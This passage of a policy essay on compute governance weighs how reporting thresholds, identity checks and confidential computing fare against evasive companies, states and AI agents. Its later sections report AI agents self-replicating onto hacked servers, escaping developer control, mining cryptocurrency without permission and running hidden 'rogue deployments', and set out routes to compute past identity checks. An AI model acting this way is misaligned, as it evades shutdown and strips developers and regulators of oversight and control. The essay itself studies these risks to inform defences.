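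A compute threshold would not require a cloud company to report this customer, even if the company knew the customer's name and could read the whole job. Encryption therefore doesn't affect whether such a threshold catches criminals.

Compute monitoring could apply earlier, when a developer trains the model that criminals later download. But criminals may not have to wait long for a capable open model. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

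### A company that would rather not report

A company can't hide 32,000 rented chips from its provider, but it can lie about what they are doing. Suppose it rents 100,000 chips and says they all run a chatbot, while 32,000 of them train a new model. The provider can tell from its bill that the company had enough computing for three training runs of 10^26 operations, but not whether it did one. If the job is confidential, a suspicious provider would have to measure power use and network traffic, or make the company prove what it ran.

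The company has little reason to hide the run under today's rules. Confidential mode would add perhaps $43 million to $56 million to a $430 million bill, if the 10–13% slowdown on one server held for the whole run. Disguising the training as other work would add between $170 million and $970 million, if the losses that Gargiulo and Kulp measured on single chips applied. Either method would cost far more than filing the report or paying the fine under California's law, which is at most $1 million.

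A ban would change this calculation, and so would a licence requirement if the company expected to be refused. The November export rule already gives some Chinese companies a strong motive to hide their ownership, but encryption does little to conceal that.

Encryption is a bigger problem for rules about content, such as the revoked American threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A run of that size takes only about 32 chips for 90 days, and confidential mode hides what kind of data the model is trained on. A tenant can therefore afford enough compute to break the rule and use encryption to hide the violation from an honest provider. How much this matters depends on whether a model of that size is dangerous, which was assumed rather than established when the threshold was set.

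### When the developer owns the machines

Confidential computing hides a customer's work from the cloud provider that runs the chips. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to hide from, so it can run a secret job on ordinary chips without encryption. The regulator sees only what the developer chooses to report, unless the regulator has its own meters or inspectors in the building.

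Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover companies that provide compute to themselves, so that a developer couldn't escape them by calling its work "internal" or failing to list itself as a customer. They also included developers with close ties to a provider, such as OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, though such ties don't show that anyone is colluding.

A colluding provider could change the billing records, which are the hardest evidence for an ordinary customer to falsify. It could report a training run as inference, or divide one customer's chips among several invented customers. It would find it harder to hide a new building from the electricity company or a large order from NVIDIA, but a provider that already has hundreds of thousands of chips could change what some of them do instead.

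Encryption could still help a provider that prefers not to know what a customer is running, even if the provider falsifies nothing. The provider could offer confidential mode, ask no questions and later say truthfully that it couldn't read the job. Forged bills leave evidence of a crime, but deliberate ignorance is harder to prove, which is why the 2024 US draft rule counted wilful blindness as knowledge.

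A company might also use confidential mode to hide a project from its own technicians, any of whom could go to a regulator. The technicians would still see that the chips were busy. The engineers building the model would have to know what it was, so confidential mode would reduce the number of possible whistleblowers, but not to zero.

### A state with its own data centres

A state can do all of this and also control the police, the power company and access to the site. Gloria Z contrasts a state with the usual opponent in confidential computing, a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners for money. A state might have physical access to the machines long before an inspector arrives, influence over the chip makers, and an intelligence service to help with the deception.

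Encryption gives such a state almost nothing it doesn't already have. The state would gain more by breaking trusted hardware, because it could then send inspectors false attestations about its own machines.

A state that rents chips abroad is in a different position because it is a tenant. Confidential mode might hide its data from the host country. But that country could have physical access to the servers, and researchers have shown how much an attacker can do with such access. A government with enough chips at home would probably keep its most secret work there.

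Without an international agreement, a state that trains a model in secret may not be breaking any rule, and nobody has a right to inspect it. If there is an agreement, a state caught cheating risks the other members abandoning their own restraint. Gloria Z expects governments to be most tempted to cheat when they believe that others already are. A state that believes this has less to lose if it is caught, because it thinks the agreement is failing anyway.

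### An AI agent that finds its own compute

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it carry out long tasks by itself. Some researchers worry that an agent could obtain compute without its developer's consent and keep running after someone tried to switch it off.

How independent an AI agent could become depends on where its weights are. An agent can rent a server to hold its files and programs while the model stays on the developer's chips. The developer can then stop the agent by blocking its requests to the model. To escape that control, the agent would have to copy the weights elsewhere or switch to an open model.

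AISI tests the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of tasks that includes buying compute from a cloud company and passing the know-your-customer checks of financial services. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at copying themselves to new machines and staying there. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that a real-world agent would have to complete the whole sequence undetected.

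In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told each AI agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, rather than rent one, and set up a working copy of a model there. The open Qwen model copied itself. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model.

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
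| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 33% |

The percentages leave out attempts that the model refused. This matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused 46 of 82. Each percentage comes from only 36 to 48 attempts, but Claude's improvement within nine months is too large to be chance. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

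The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a known kind of weakness, no further defences and accessible login details. The researchers also gave the agent each server's address. A copy also needs a server with suitable GPUs, and few machines exposed to the internet have them. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

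### How serious the threat from agents is

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that AI agents could soon be able to pay for their own operation. They say an agent's expected income would have to cover its costs, including chips, tools and failed attempts, and new copies would have to appear faster than anyone shuts down the old ones.

The income needed is small. At $1 to $2 an hour, an A100 costs $168 to $336 a week. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, which would pay for one chip at the lower end of that range. But they also cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a lot since then, so that figure is probably out of date. More recently, *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents operating on shrinking budgets, whose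 first income came from selling a book that one of them had written.

Qu and colleagues reply to doubters that an agent needs just one profitable kind of work, even if that work pays only some of the time. They also argue that strict cloud companies would make such agents rarer but couldn't rule them out, because an agent could move to another provider or country.

The second condition depends on how quickly defenders react. Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour and a one-in-three success rate, a single agent would make about 80 copies in ten days, not counting copies made by the copies. This would require at least 80 vulnerable machines with the right chips, and defenders would have to take as long to detect a sudden takeover of their GPUs as they do to detect an ordinary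 intrusion.

The sceptics quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks than about self-replication. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself at present because it needs so much hardware. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would also attract attention. These are good reasons to doubt that a frontier model could spread unnoticed, but they are weaker for a model with 27 billion weights that runs on one chip.

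Sources also disagree about whether an agent would try to copy itself without instructions. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its tests by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models did try to copy themselves, but mostly in situations designed to provoke it, such as telling a model that its developer would replace it. Live Science also mentions an experimental agent, described by researchers linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That case is closer to the present concern about unapproved uses of compute than a laboratory test in which researchers asked for copies.

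By October 2026, agents had already broken into other people's systems and broken out of their own restrictions, according to Sourbut (2026) in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Sourbut still considered a full escape hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

### What identity checks would change for agents

An AI agent has no passport, so it would find it harder to rent chips from a provider that requires one. Qu and colleagues treat accounts that require an identity as a weak point for an agent with money but no copies elsewhere, because closing the account stops the agent. But checks designed for customers who spend tens of millions of dollars would not cover an agent renting one A100. To cover such an agent, providers would have to check everyone who rents a chip, and the privacy objection is strongest against checks that broad.

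Even then, a form and a scanned document might not be enough to stop an AI agent from opening an account. The RepliBench results suggest that models are already fairly good at the early steps of obtaining money and compute. A live interview would be harder to pass, but an agent might pay someone to open the account. Qu and colleagues point to a website where agents can hire people for physical tasks.

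Some sellers don't ask buyers to identify themselves. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes one, Venice.ai, which sells access to open models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Heim and colleagues' proposal excludes services that offer only ready-made models, so its rules for compute providers would not cover such a purchase. An agent that breaks into a server, as in the Palisade tests, does not have to pass an identity check.

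Confidential computing adds a further difficulty because an agent in a TEE can create secret keys that even the person who launched it can't extract (*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, 2026). That person then can't take control of the agent's money or sign messages in its place. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied a real experiment of this kind, Spore.fun, in which agents ran on TEE-secured blockchains, had their own cryptocurrency wallets and social-media accounts, and could produce successors.

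The machine's owner can still turn it off. Encryption would mainly hinder the investigation afterwards, since the police couldn't read the machine's memory to find the other copies. Even a light identity check would help the investigation, because it might lead to a person or to other rentals under the same name. Heim and colleagues also suggested that providers could disable AI systems that behave like computer worms, which doesn't require knowing who the customer is.

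An AI agent inside an AI company may not need to rent or steal computing power elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed this risk with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR didn't think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to shut down, but it expected that to change substantially within months.

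Such an agent would use chips that the company already owns or rents, so no provider would see a new customer. To catch the agent, the company would have to notice that some of its computing had no approved purpose. One per cent of OpenAI's estimated fleet is about 17,000 H100 equivalents, thousands of times what a small open model needs. A company that can account for every chip to an outside inspector would also be better at finding an agent that uses them without permission.
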